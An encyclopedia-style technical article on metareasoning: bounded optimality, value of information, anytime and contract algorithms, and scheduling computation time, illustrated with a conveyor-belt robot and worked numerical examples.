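# Bounded optimality, anytime algorithms and metareasoning about how much to compute

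## Why an agent must count the cost of thinking

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Most agents compute something before they act, but computation takes time, and the surroundings change in the meantime. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning to decide which computations to run and when to stop and act. AI researchers worked out its main ideas between about 1987 and 1991, building on older work in economics and statistics.

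### A robot at a conveyor belt

A robot stands beside a conveyor belt. Someone puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, behind a partition that hides them from the robot. Once an object passes the partition, the robot has until the object reaches the end of the belt to identify it and respond, perhaps by pressing a button that sends it to the right bin. Identifying an object takes a lot of computation, and the longer the robot analyzes the object's image, the more likely it is to get the answer right. Dean and Boddy used this example in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988) to introduce planning problems in which the time available to work out a response varies.

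Deliberation is the computation an agent does to choose an action before taking it. A robot handling objects on a belt can deliberate from the moment it can first predict an object's arrival until it must start its response to finish in time. If the object travels for ten seconds and the robot only has to press a button, which takes almost no time, it can deliberate for nearly all ten. If it has to reach out and grasp the object, which takes four seconds, it has six. The deadline can also change while the robot is deliberating, because switching from the button to the grasp moves it four seconds earlier. There may also be several objects on the belt at once, in which case the robot must divide one processor's time among them.

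To say that one use of those ten seconds is better than another, we need a measure of success. Decision theory uses utility, a number that represents how strongly a decision-maker prefers an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the relevant quantity is expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (2001), write it like this for a choice c with possible outcomes o:

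EU(c) = Σ P(o | c) × U(o)

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the machine parts on the belt are sound and 20% are cracked. Passing a sound part has a utility of 10, while passing a cracked one has a utility of −30 because it will break something later. Any part the robot doesn't pass goes into the scrap bin, which has a utility of 0. Passing a part without a close look then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, which is better than scrapping it.

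In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for representing what an agent wants with a single number, its utility. In one version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the agent can rank all gambles consistently, holds no outcome to be infinitely better than another, and keeps its preference between two gambles when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The theorem describes which choices are consistent with one another but doesn't account for the time an agent needs to find them.

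Suppose a program classifies every part on the belt perfectly but takes twelve seconds to do it. Each part drops off the end after ten seconds, so the program always earns 0, while a crude program that passes every part earns an average of 2 per part. Making the perfect program efficient in the usual computer science sense may not help. Theorists often accept an answer that is only probably right, or close to the best, if an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Dean and Boddy thought this concession too small, because a polynomial-time algorithm can still finish too late. They wanted algorithms that give the best answer they can in whatever time is available, and named them anytime algorithms.

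### Standards of rationality

What, then, should a designer aim for? Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), distinguish several standards that people often run together.

A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given the information it has so far. It need not be omniscient, so a perfectly rational robot can pass a cracked part if no camera could show the crack. But it must act optimally even while it is thinking. If a robot thinks for three seconds before acting, doing nothing counts as its action during that time. Since choosing takes computation and computation takes time, Russell and Subramanian conclude that no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments.

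Calculative rationality is a weaker standard, which requires only that an agent eventually return the choice that would have been rational when it began to deliberate. The twelve-second classifier meets it, and so does a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. Much AI theory up to the 1990s aimed at this standard, in the hope that engineers could start with a program that was right in principle and then speed it up. Russell and Subramanian suspected that such programs are poor starting points, but admitted they had no proof.

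For each decision, a metalevel-rational agent finds the best combination of a sequence of computations and the action they select. Reasoning about what to do in the world is at the object level, and reasoning about which object-level computations to run is at the metalevel. In chess with a time limit for each move, the computations are expansions of positions in the tree of possible continuations. The agent would run whichever sequence of expansions leads it to the best move before time runs out.

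Finding the best sequence of computations is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem, and the definition of metalevel rationality ignores this work. The standard also rewards luck. A sequence may count as the best because it happened to stop on a good move that further analysis would have led the program to abandon. Practical systems therefore only approximate metalevel rationality, for example with simple rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead.

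Russell and Subramanian prefer the standard of bounded optimality, under which an agent's program must do at least as well as any other program its machine could run in its environment. Russell (2017) defends this standard in *Defining Intelligence*. He argues that asking which action is rational for a limited machine means asking what it should do when it cannot calculate what it should do, and that this question has no answer. One can only ask how to configure the machine so that it does well on average.

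### From Simon and Good to the AI of the 1980s

This worry predates these definitions. In the 1940s and 1950s, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued that a theory of choice should fit the information and computing power that real organisms have, and coined the term "bounded rationality." He used chess as one example, since working the game out exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. He mostly proposed satisficing, in which the agent stops searching once it finds something good enough. Economists and psychologists have since used "bounded rationality" for many kinds of departures from the ideal, including habits and biases. Schut and Wooldridge point out that AI researchers tend to use the term more narrowly, for limits on time and computing power.

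The British statistician I. J. Good came closer to a formal principle. Good remarked in 1952 that the rules of rational behavior are themselves costly to follow, and was writing of rationality of "types I and II" by the time of *How Rational Should a Manager be?* (1962). *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971), Good's half-joking letter to a statistics journal, lists type II rationality as the first of eleven points on which Bayesians may differ, and defines it as the recommendation to maximize expected utility "allowing for the cost of theorizing." Type I rationality is the same principle without that allowance. Russell and Subramanian equate type II with metalevel rationality, but concede that Good may have meant the design of a whole agent rather than the handling of each decision.

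AI researchers began working seriously on the problem in the late 1980s. Eric Horvitz, then in medical computer science at Stanford, was working on programs that use probabilities to reason about diagnoses. For many realistic networks of symptoms and diseases, exact reasoning is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that handles every case in polynomial time. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz argued that delay can do so much harm that a rough method has a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even when the rough method is certain to fall short of the best answer. He split the value of running a program into the value of the result and the cost of getting it. For a physician, that cost could include the wait and the difficulty of following the program's explanation.

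Dean and Boddy's paper followed a year later. Between 1989 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then used an idea from decision analysis to develop a general method for estimating how much an individual computation is likely to improve a decision.

### The value of information

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the theory of information value in 1966. The value of information is the average improvement it brings to the decision you are about to make. In the machine parts example, passing a part without a close look has an expected utility of 2. If the robot could learn for certain whether a part is cracked, it would pass the sound ones and scrap the rest, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Perfect information is worth 8 − 2 = 6 per part, so the robot should give up at most 6 units of utility to get it.

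Information is seldom perfect. Suppose the robot can run a scan that gives the correct reading 90% of the time, whether the part is sound or cracked.

| | Sound part | Cracked part | Expected contribution if the robot passes it | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reads "sound" | 0.72 | 0.02 | 7.2 − 0.6 = 6.6 | Pass |
| Scan reads "cracked" | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.8 − 5.4 = −4.6 | Scrap (0) |

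The second and third columns give the probability of each combination. The robot's expected value per part is 6.6 with the scan and 2 without it, so the scan adds 4.6 before accounting for the time it takes. If each second of scanning loses the robot 1 in neglected work elsewhere, a three-second scan yields a net gain of 1.6. A five-second scan yields a net loss of 0.4, so the robot should pass the part without scanning it.

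If 99% of parts are sound and the other numbers stay the same, passing a part without a scan is worth 9.6. Even after a reading of "cracked," the part is still about eleven times more likely to be sound than cracked, and passing it is still the better choice. The scan is as accurate as before and still changes what the robot believes, but it is worth nothing because no reading would change what the robot does.

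In the standard theory, free information never has a negative expected value, because the agent can always ignore it. Good published a proof in 1967. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports the traditional reply that apparent counterexamples involve a hidden cost of learning. That cost may be delay. Schut and Wooldridge describe MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infections. When a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection with certainty, MYCIN could not reach a decision before then, but doctors must often begin treatment based on early signs of bacterial growth.

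Strictly speaking, a computation gives the agent no new information. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this difficulty in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the bettor already knows, so the theory requires the bettor to work it out, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage doubted that anyone could add the cost of thinking to the theory without paradox. Metareasoning researchers mostly avoid the problem. As *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) explains, they treat a computation as an action that may change the agent's state of information and so improve its later choice. The agent can then use the same method to value running the scan and thinking harder about an image already in memory. The method is usable even though Savage's doubt about the foundations remains unresolved.

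### Markov decision processes

The scan example involves two choices in a row: whether to scan, and what to do afterwards. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model for choices in sequence when chance affects the results. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a taken in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), which may be negative. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A rule that picks an action for every state is a policy. If the process eventually ends, the value of a state under the best policy satisfies

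V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The best policy takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. For a part that the robot has not yet scanned, with 80% of parts sound, passing gives 2 and scrapping gives 0. A three-second scan has a reward of −3, followed by a 0.74 probability of a "sound" reading, a state with a value of about 8.9, and a 0.26 probability of a "cracked" reading, a state with a value of 0. The total is about 3.6, so the best policy scans first and then acts on the reading. The states in this process are beliefs about the part, since the robot never sees the crack directly. *Learning to select computations* (2017) models deliberation in the same way, with beliefs as states and computations as actions, plus one action that ends deliberation and acts on the current belief.

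### Limits and caps

The robot in these examples has to stop thinking because the belt ends, its processor is slow, or other parts need attention. A designer could also make it think less than would be useful, for example by programming it to deliberate for at most two seconds per part even though it has ten. This kind of limit, which a designer chooses and neither the hardware nor the situation requires, is a cap.

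A program given only a countdown could not distinguish a cap from a deadline. They differ in the value of further thinking. Once the part has dropped off the belt, more thought is worth nothing because there is no action left to improve. When a two-second cap cuts deliberation short, the part is still in reach. The three-second scan would still have a net value of 1.6, and the robot gives that up on every part, earning 2 instead of 3.6. By the robot's own utility function the cap is a pure loss, so a designer who wants it needs a reason that the function leaves out, such as predictable running times or concern about what a more capable system could work out if it had longer.

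In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the machine determines which programs can run, and designers choose among them. A cap rules out some programs that the machine could run. It is not always easy to tell whether the designer chose a limit freely or the situation required it. If the designer picked two seconds because the same processor must also steer a second arm, the situation does require some such limit. The figure of 1.6 per part then overstates the loss, because it leaves out what the second arm does with the time.

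## Algorithms that give better answers the longer they run

Dean and Boddy listed three properties of the anytime algorithms they wanted for robots. A scheduler can suspend and resume such an algorithm with almost no overhead, the algorithm has some answer ready whenever someone stops it, and its answers improve with running time in a well-behaved way. Dean and Boddy thought that only the last two properties really set anytime algorithms apart, since a computer can suspend most programs with little overhead.

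Many older methods are anytime algorithms. Hill climbing, for example, starts from any solution and keeps making small changes that improve it. Someone who stops it early gets the best solution it has found so far.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer after each amount of running time. The simplest profile in Dean and Boddy's analysis is one-shot, meaning the answer is worth nothing until the program finishes and does not improve after that. The twelve-second classifier has this profile. In a linear profile, every extra second adds the same amount of quality, forever or up to a ceiling. In a profile with diminishing returns, quality keeps rising, but each second adds no more than the one before.

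A one-shot program is sometimes the better choice. Suppose one takes eight seconds to label a part perfectly, for a quality of 1. An anytime classifier reaches a quality of 1 − 2^(−t/3) after t seconds, so its shortfall halves every three seconds. If nine seconds are available for every part, the one-shot program scores 1 and the anytime classifier scores 0.875. Now suppose the average is still nine seconds, but half the parts get three seconds and the other half get fifteen. The one-shot program scores 0 on the three-second parts and averages 0.5, while the anytime classifier averages 0.73.

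Dean and Boddy made the same distinction in general terms. One-shot programs do well when the available time varies little and their designers have tuned them to the average, or when a nearly optimal answer takes only a small part of the usual time. Dean and Boddy thought such planning problems were fairly rare.

### Anytime path search

A* (pronounced "A-star") is a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network of points, such as a robot's route through a warehouse. It keeps a list of points that it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it expands the most promising one, which means taking it off the list and adding its neighbors. It ranks each point n by

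f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the best known path from the start to n and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. If h never overestimates, the first path A* settles on is a cheapest one. But A* may take very long to settle, because it must first rule out every alternative that might be cheaper.

Weighted A* instead ranks points by f′(n) = g(n) + w × h(n), where w is greater than 1. The larger weight on h(n) makes the search favor points that seem close to the goal. Weighted A* usually finds a path much sooner, and that path's cost is at most w times the lowest possible.

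Hansen and Zhou (2007), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, observed that the search need not stop at its first path. Their algorithm continues after finding one, using the weighted score f′ to choose which point to expand next and the unweighted score f to decide which points to discard. Since h never overestimates, no extension of the current path to n can cost less than f(n), so the algorithm discards n if f(n) is at least the cost of the best complete path so far.

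In a small example with a weight of 2, the robot can go from the start to point A by a path of length 6 or to point B by a path of length 2. Point C lies beyond B.

| Point | Cost so far, g | Estimated cost to goal, h | f = g + h | f′ = g + 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 | 11 |

1. After expanding the start, the search has A and B on its list. It expands A, which has the lower f′, and finds that the goal is 4 further on. It now has a path that costs 10.
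2. Only B is left on the list, with an f of 8. The cheapest path therefore costs at least 8, and the path in hand is at most 25% too expensive.
3. If there is time, the search expands B and adds C, whose f of 8 is still below 10.
4. It expands C and reaches the goal at a total cost of 8. The list is now empty, which proves that this path is the cheapest.

Plain A* would have expanded the start, B and C, but not A. The anytime version found a usable path after two expansions instead of three, but needed four to finish. Once it had found its first path, it also had upper and lower bounds on the best possible cost, so it could report how far off its answer might be.

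In Hansen and Zhou's experiments, the search often found the best solution early and spent most of its time proving that nothing better existed. When it aligned sets of five protein sequences, it found the best alignment after about 10% of the running time. Results on eight benchmark planning problems varied much more. With a weight of 2, the search found the best plan for a block-stacking problem after 0.2% of its expansions, but for an elevator problem only after 98.6%. Raising the weight to 10 reduced the elevator figure to 21.4%. But with a weight of 5, the search ran out of memory before finding any solution to a problem from the card game Freecell, which it had solved with a weight of 2. Hansen and Zhou concluded that setting the weight unavoidably takes some trial and error.

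Another approach, Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*), searches repeatedly, lowering the weight each time and reusing work from earlier passes (Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, 2003). After each pass, its path costs at most the current weight times the optimum. In a small grid example with weights of 2.5, 1.5 and 1, the second pass expanded 1 cell, while a fresh search with the same weight expanded 15. The three passes expanded 23 cells in total, compared with 20 for a single search for the best path.

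Likhachev and colleagues also tried ARA* on a simulated robot arm with six joints and over 3 billion possible positions. It found a first movement, within a factor of three of the best, in about 0.05 seconds. A direct search for the best movement ran out of memory. In a simpler setting, the direct search finished in 5.3 minutes. ARA* gave answers along the way and reached the same proven optimum in 5.5 minutes, about 4% longer.

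Hansen and Zhou found that this advantage does not carry over to every problem. On the Eight Puzzle, a three-by-three sliding-tile puzzle, ARA* with a starting weight of 3 expanded more than four times as many positions as their own method. ARA* saves effort by waiting to re-expand positions, even when it finds a better path to them. Hansen and Zhou argue that this delay does little harm when many paths are almost equally good, as in robot movement, but can hide the few good solutions of a puzzle.

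### Bounded conditioning

Anytime methods also exist for reasoning with probabilities. A belief network represents propositions, such as "the patient has an infection," as nodes, with arrows between those that depend on each other. A program can compute the probabilities in time proportional to the size of the network if at most one route connects any two nodes, but loops make the problem hard.

Conditioning, a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, removes the loops by assuming values for a few well-chosen nodes. The program solves the simplified network once for every combination of assumed values, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its combination given the evidence. This gives the exact answer, but with n yes-or-no nodes the program has to solve the network 2^n times.

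In *Bounded Conditioning*, Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (1989) turned this into an anytime algorithm. When a new observation arrives, their program updates the weights and solves the combinations from heaviest to lightest. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so setting the probability for each unsolved combination to 0 gives a lower bound on the answer, and setting it to 1 gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the total weight of the unsolved combinations.

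Suppose that there are four combinations and that the question is whether the patient has an infection.

| Combination solved | Weight | Probability of infection under it | Lower bound so far | Upper bound so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

If the doctor would treat any patient whose probability of infection is above 0.6, the program can stop after the second combination. Although the last two would change the calculated probability, they have no value for the decision because the doctor would treat the patient either way.

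How fast the gap closes depends on how unequal the weights are. Horvitz and colleagues worked through a case with 15 yes-or-no nodes, which have 32,768 combinations. If all the weights are equal, the gap shrinks linearly, and solving 15% of the combinations settles 15% of the total weight. If each node independently has a 75% chance of being true, the heaviest 15% of the combinations carry about 85% of the weight, so solving those first gives diminishing returns.

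Horvitz and colleagues also ran the program on a 37-node network for intensive-care medicine. Five nodes were enough to cut all the loops. They had 108 combinations of values, each of which took about five seconds to solve, so a complete answer took nine minutes. The gap between the bounds shrank roughly exponentially, with most of the narrowing early in the run. In another test, four observations arrived one at a time, each after the program had solved only 40 of the 108 combinations for the one before. The program then had to bound the weights too, but it still narrowed the answer substantially with a fraction of the full work. They described these tests as preliminary.

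### Measuring a profile

To measure a profile, researchers choose a scale of quality, run the algorithm on many problems, record the quality of its answer at regular intervals and average the results. For the Eight Puzzle, Hansen and Zhou subtracted from 1 the fraction by which a solution exceeded the shortest one, so a 24-move solution scored 0.8 if the shortest took 20 moves. They averaged the scores over every possible starting position. Of the three weights they tested, 1.3 did best overall, but not at every running time.

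Calculating the score requires knowing the shortest solution. For harder problems, Lemons, Ruml and colleagues (2023), in *Triangle Search*, divided the cost of the best known solution by the cost of the current one, and counted a run with no solution yet as 0. Their new algorithm, triangle search, beat earlier anytime searches, including ARA*, in most of their tests. On a larger sliding-tile puzzle, it had the best average quality at nearly all times. But when the task was to sort a stack of 50 pancakes by flipping the top part, at least one version of ARA* had solved every problem before triangle search solved any. A designer who measures an algorithm's profile on one class of problems therefore can't assume that it holds for another.

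Averages can also mislead within a single class of problems. Suppose a search jumps from no answer to a good answer, at a different time on each problem. The average answer quality over a hundred problems rises smoothly, although the quality in any single run does not. A designer who infers diminishing returns from that curve will expect half the running time to produce a fair answer, but on many problems it will produce none.

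Output quality also depends on input quality. A classifier given a blurred image may need ten seconds to reach the accuracy it reaches in two with a sharp one, or may never reach it. A conditional performance profile therefore gives output quality as a function of both running time and input quality. Designers need one when they must divide time between two programs and the first program's output is the second's input.

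The robot-arm experiments of Likhachev and colleagues show how much ARA* can depend on good estimates of the remaining cost. These estimates guided the search well when every joint had the same movement cost. They were less informative when joints near the base had higher costs, and after 30 minutes ARA* could guarantee only a movement whose cost was at most 3.92 times the optimum.

### Contract algorithms

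Some algorithms give better answers with more time but must be told in advance how long they will run. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein named these contract algorithms in 1991. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives the example of approximation by dynamic programming, which fills in a table of partial results and reads the answer off it. A longer running time allows a better approximation, but the program may need all of that time to fill in the important entries, so stopping it early may give a useless result.

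Contract algorithms are often easier to design and use simpler data structures. They suit the robot if its deadline is known in advance. If it isn't, Russell and Zilberstein propose running the contract algorithm repeatedly, with contracts of 1, 2, 4, 8 units of time and so on, and keeping the answer from the longest run that has finished.

An interruption is worst just before a run ends, because the robot has spent almost all of the run's time and has no result from it.

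| Interruption just before the end of | Elapsed time | Longest finished run | Elapsed time ÷ finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Run of 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Run of 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Run of 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

The runs up to length 2^k take 2^(k+1) − 1 units in total, and the next run ends at 2^(k+2) − 1. If the algorithm is interrupted between those two times, its last finished run has length 2^k. The elapsed time is less than 4 × 2^k, so that run is more than a quarter as long as the elapsed time. Right after a run ends, it is about half as long as the elapsed time.

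This worst-case factor is called the acceleration ratio. A processor four times as fast would make up for it. Growing the contracts at a rate other than doubling doesn't lower the ratio. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) note in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* that if each run is a times as long as the last, the ratio is a²/(a − 1). That is 4.5 for a = 1.5, 4 for a = 2 and 4.5 for a = 3.

### Why no schedule beats 4

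Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) showed in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no sequence of contracts on one processor, however irregular, has a ratio below 4. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, later gave a proof for any number of processors. For one processor, their proof can be shortened as follows.

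Take any schedule with ratio r. Each run must be longer than the one before, since a shorter one would add nothing. Let x(k) be the length of run k and S(k) the total length of the first k runs. Just before run k + 1 ends, the elapsed time is S(k + 1) and the longest finished run is x(k), so

S(k + 1) ≤ r × x(k) = r × [S(k) − S(k − 1)]

Let p(k) = S(k + 1)/S(k), the factor by which the total grows when the schedule adds a run. Dividing both sides by S(k) gives

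p(k) ≤ r × [1 − 1/p(k − 1)]

For any positive p, 1 − 1/p is at most p/4, because (p − 2)² is never negative. So p(k) ≤ (r/4) × p(k − 1). If r were below 4, the growth factor would shrink by at least a fixed proportion with every run and eventually fall below 1. Adding a run to the schedule would then reduce the total, which is impossible, so r is at least 4.

With several processors the robot can run contracts side by side. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best ratio for m processors is

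(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m

This ratio is 4 for one processor, about 2.60 for two, 2.12 for three and 1.40 for ten. With m processors, the best schedule assigns contracts to them in rotation and makes each contract (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the last. As m grows, the ratio approaches 1 and the difference between contract and interruptible algorithms matters less.

The bound of 4 also assumes that the robot has no information about when the interruption will come. Angelopoulos and Kamali considered a robot with a prediction that may be wrong. The robot can stretch or shrink the doubling schedule so that one run ends at the predicted moment. The ratio is then 2 if the prediction is right and at most 4 if it is wrong. No schedule that keeps the guarantee of 4 can do better than 2 when the prediction is right. But if the interruption comes even slightly early, that run hasn't finished and the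 ratio goes back to almost 4. Aiming to finish 10% early protects against small errors and raises the ratio for a correct prediction only to about 2.2.

Often the robot has a probability distribution for the interruption time rather than a single prediction. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, showed that it can then keep the average interruption time within about 2.77 times the average finished run, while still keeping the guarantee of 4. This schedule is also a doubling schedule. Under mild assumptions, only doubling schedules reach 4, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025).

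The factor of 4 applies to time, and the loss of quality depends on the profile. If the classifier's quality is 1 − 2^(−t/3) and it has done only 9 seconds' worth of work after 36 seconds, its quality is 0.875 when it could have been nearly 1. With a linear profile, the robot could lose three quarters of the quality. The construction also starts every run from scratch. ARA* shows how much work a designer can save by changing the algorithm to reuse earlier results, since its three passes together take only 15% more work than the single best search.

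### Where the idea breaks down

All of this relies on a measure of quality. Path search uses the total weight of the path, so the program can compare each new path with the best so far. Bounded conditioning uses the gap between the bounds, but this only measures how close the program is to the answer that the network implies. If the network misrepresents the disease, the gap can close to zero around a wrong number. For a classifier at the belt, quality is the chance that the label is right. The robot can't observe that chance while the classifier runs, so it has to rely on a profile measured earlier on parts whose correct labels were known.

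Without a scale for scoring its answers, a program can't protect itself against answers that get worse. Beam search explores a network level by level and keeps only a fixed number of points at each level. Lemons and colleagues report that a wider beam sometimes returns a worse solution, though one would expect it to take longer and find a better one. A program that can score its solutions can avoid this problem by remembering the best. If a classifier changes its label from "sound" to "cracked" after eight seconds, the robot has no such score for deciding which label to keep.

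For some tasks, a partial answer has no value. A route that ends at a river without a bridge, for example, doesn't get a robot across. Even anytime path search returns nothing until it finds its first complete path, and on the Freecell problem with a weight of 5 it never found one. Doubling the contract length on each run doesn't help much either. If the shortest useful contract takes an hour, the robot may have to wait almost four hours for an answer.

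## Dividing a time budget among several computations

When several parts are on the belt at once, the robot must decide which one to think about and for how long. Dean and Boddy called this problem deliberation scheduling. To solve it, the robot needs a performance profile for each computation, so that it can compare how much another second would improve each result.

### Working backwards from the last event

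If every profile is a straight line with no ceiling, the robot should work on whichever part still on the belt has the steepest line. With diminishing returns this rule fails, because the gain from another second on a part shrinks as the robot works on it. Dean and Boddy's algorithm for this case plans the time in reverse. It starts with the stretch just before the last event, cuts it into small slices, and gives each slice to the computation that gains most from it. Then it moves back to the stretch before that, where one more event is still to come and its computation can also receive time.

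Suppose that parts A, B and C reach the end of the belt after 4, 6 and 12 seconds, and that the classifier's quality on each part is 1 − 2^(−t/3) after t seconds.

| Stretch of time | Parts still on the belt | Time given | Totals for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 s | C | 6 s to C | 0, 0, 6 |
| 4 to 6 s | B, C | 2 s to B | 0, 2, 6 |
| 0 to 4 s | A, B, C | 3 s to A, 1 s to B | 3, 3, 6 |

In the last row, A first gets two seconds, so that it catches up with B, and the two then share the remaining time. The robot carries out the plan in order of deadline, spending three seconds on A, three on B and six on C. The qualities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, for a total of 1.75.

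A robot that planned forwards, always working on the part that gains most at that moment, would divide the first four seconds equally among all three parts and end with a total of about 1.54. Its mistake is to spend early seconds on C, when six later seconds will go to C alone.

Allocating time slice by slice is safe only when returns diminish. A one-shot program gains nothing from its first slice, so this rule might never start it. Dean and Boddy note that one-shot programs need a different scheduling method, whose running time grows with the size of the numbers in the problem.

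The algorithm also assumes that the robot can predict events quickly and get their times right, has a separate program for each type of event, and can switch between programs without any overhead. Dean and Boddy thought that designers could relax these assumptions for many realistic problems. They were more worried about the assumption that the total utility is the sum of the utilities of the responses. If the best way to handle one event depends on how the robot handles another, the programs have to communicate and the analysis becomes much more complicated.

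The remaining assumptions are that acting takes almost no time and that more computation never makes a response worse. The second assumption can fail if the robot has to photograph a part before analyzing it. An earlier photograph leaves more time for analysis, but the robot must extrapolate further from old data. Dean and Boddy also assumed that scheduling itself takes no time, which is reasonable if there are few events, because the robot has to redo the schedule each time it predicts a new event.

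### Modules that feed one another

In the belt example, thinking about one part doesn't help with another. Russell and Zilberstein studied systems in which one module's output is the next module's input, such as a repair system that diagnoses a fault and then chooses a treatment. A longer diagnosis gives the treatment module better input but less time to use it.

Suppose that the diagnosis is right with probability 1 − e^(−t1) after t1 seconds. Given a right diagnosis, the treatment module finds a treatment that works with probability 1 − e^(−2·t2) after t2 seconds. A wrong diagnosis always leads to failure, so the system succeeds with probability

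(1 − e^(−t1)) × (1 − e^(−2·t2))

The system has three seconds in total. An even split succeeds 74% of the time. At the best split, moving a tiny amount of time from one module to the other makes no difference, which gives the condition

1/(e^(t1) − 1) = 2/(e^(2·t2) − 1)

With t1 + t2 = 3, the best split is about 1.8 seconds for diagnosis and 1.2 for treatment, and the system succeeds about 76% of the time. The slower module gets more time. Reversing the split would lower the success rate to 68%.

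Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, solved a version in which the quality of the whole system is the sum of the modules' qualities. If the modules improve at rates λ1 and λ2 and the total time is t, the first module should get

t1 = (ln λ1 − ln λ2 + λ2 × t)/(λ1 + λ2)

For rates of 1 and 2 and a total of three seconds, this is 1.77 seconds, almost the same as before. With only 0.3 seconds, the formula gives a negative number, which means that treatment should get all the time. If the probabilities multiply, however, giving treatment all the time would make failure certain, and the best split is close to even. The designer therefore has to know how the qualities combine as well as how fast each module improves.

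### Compiling larger systems

Solving such equations while the robot is running would use up time that the modules need. Zilberstein's method solves them in advance, in a step called compilation. The compiler takes the profiles of all the modules and calculates the best way to divide each possible total time among them. It then inserts code that starts each module with its share. For the repair system, the compiler produces a table like this.

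| Total time | Diagnosis | Treatment | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.55 s | 0.45 s | 25% |
| 2 s | 1.16 s | 0.84 s | 56% |
| 3 s | 1.80 s | 1.20 s | 76% |
| 4 s | 2.45 s | 1.55 s | 87% |

The first and last columns are a performance profile for the pair, so a larger system can treat the pair as one module. Each module has diminishing returns on its own, but the pair does not at the start, since the first second adds 25 percentage points and the next adds 31. Dean and Boddy's slice-by-slice rule is therefore not guaranteed to allocate time optimally if it is applied to the pair. The pair is also a contract algorithm, because stopping it before the treatment module has run leaves the robot with no treatment.

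Zilberstein's local compilation builds up a large system in this way, combining each module with the ones that feed it directly. It gives the best possible division under three conditions, and its running time grows only linearly with the number of modules:

- The system is a tree, meaning that no module's output goes to more than one other module.
- Better input always improves a module's output.
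- The number of inputs to any one module has a fixed limit.

The tree condition is the most restrictive. Suppose a vision module sends its result to two programs, one that finds obstacles and one that finds landmarks, and a planner uses the output of both. The system needs to run the vision module only once, but a compiler that treats each branch separately will set aside time for it twice, possibly in different amounts.

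Zilberstein reports that finding the best division of time is NP-complete in the strong sense for systems with shared modules, which means it stays hard even if all the numbers involved are small. A compiler can still search for the best division in a small system. For larger systems, Zilberstein developed approximate methods that run efficiently but don't guarantee finding it.

A compiled division relies on expected quality, but a module may do better or worse than expected. If the system can measure the quality of the finished diagnosis, it can divide the remaining time again. To do so quickly, it needs a compiled table for each set of modules that may remain.

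Zilberstein describes a simulated robot that used this approach to divide its time between a vision module and a route planner. The planner found routes about 10% longer than the shortest in about 30% of the time a standard search took. In another project, a student built a two-module system for diagnosing equipment faults and made it interruptible by running it with repeated contracts. The repeated contracts slowed the system by a factor of about 2, compared with the worst case of 4.

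### When plans expire during the search

The methods so far assume that each computation serves its own purpose or contributes to a joint result. But a planner often has several candidate plans and needs only one to work. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that can reach the airport by bus or by taxi. The bus plan is useful only if the agent finishes computing it before the bus leaves. In another example, two plans each need five more minutes of computation, and both expire in six minutes. Dividing the time equally guarantees that both fail, so the planner should spend it on just one.

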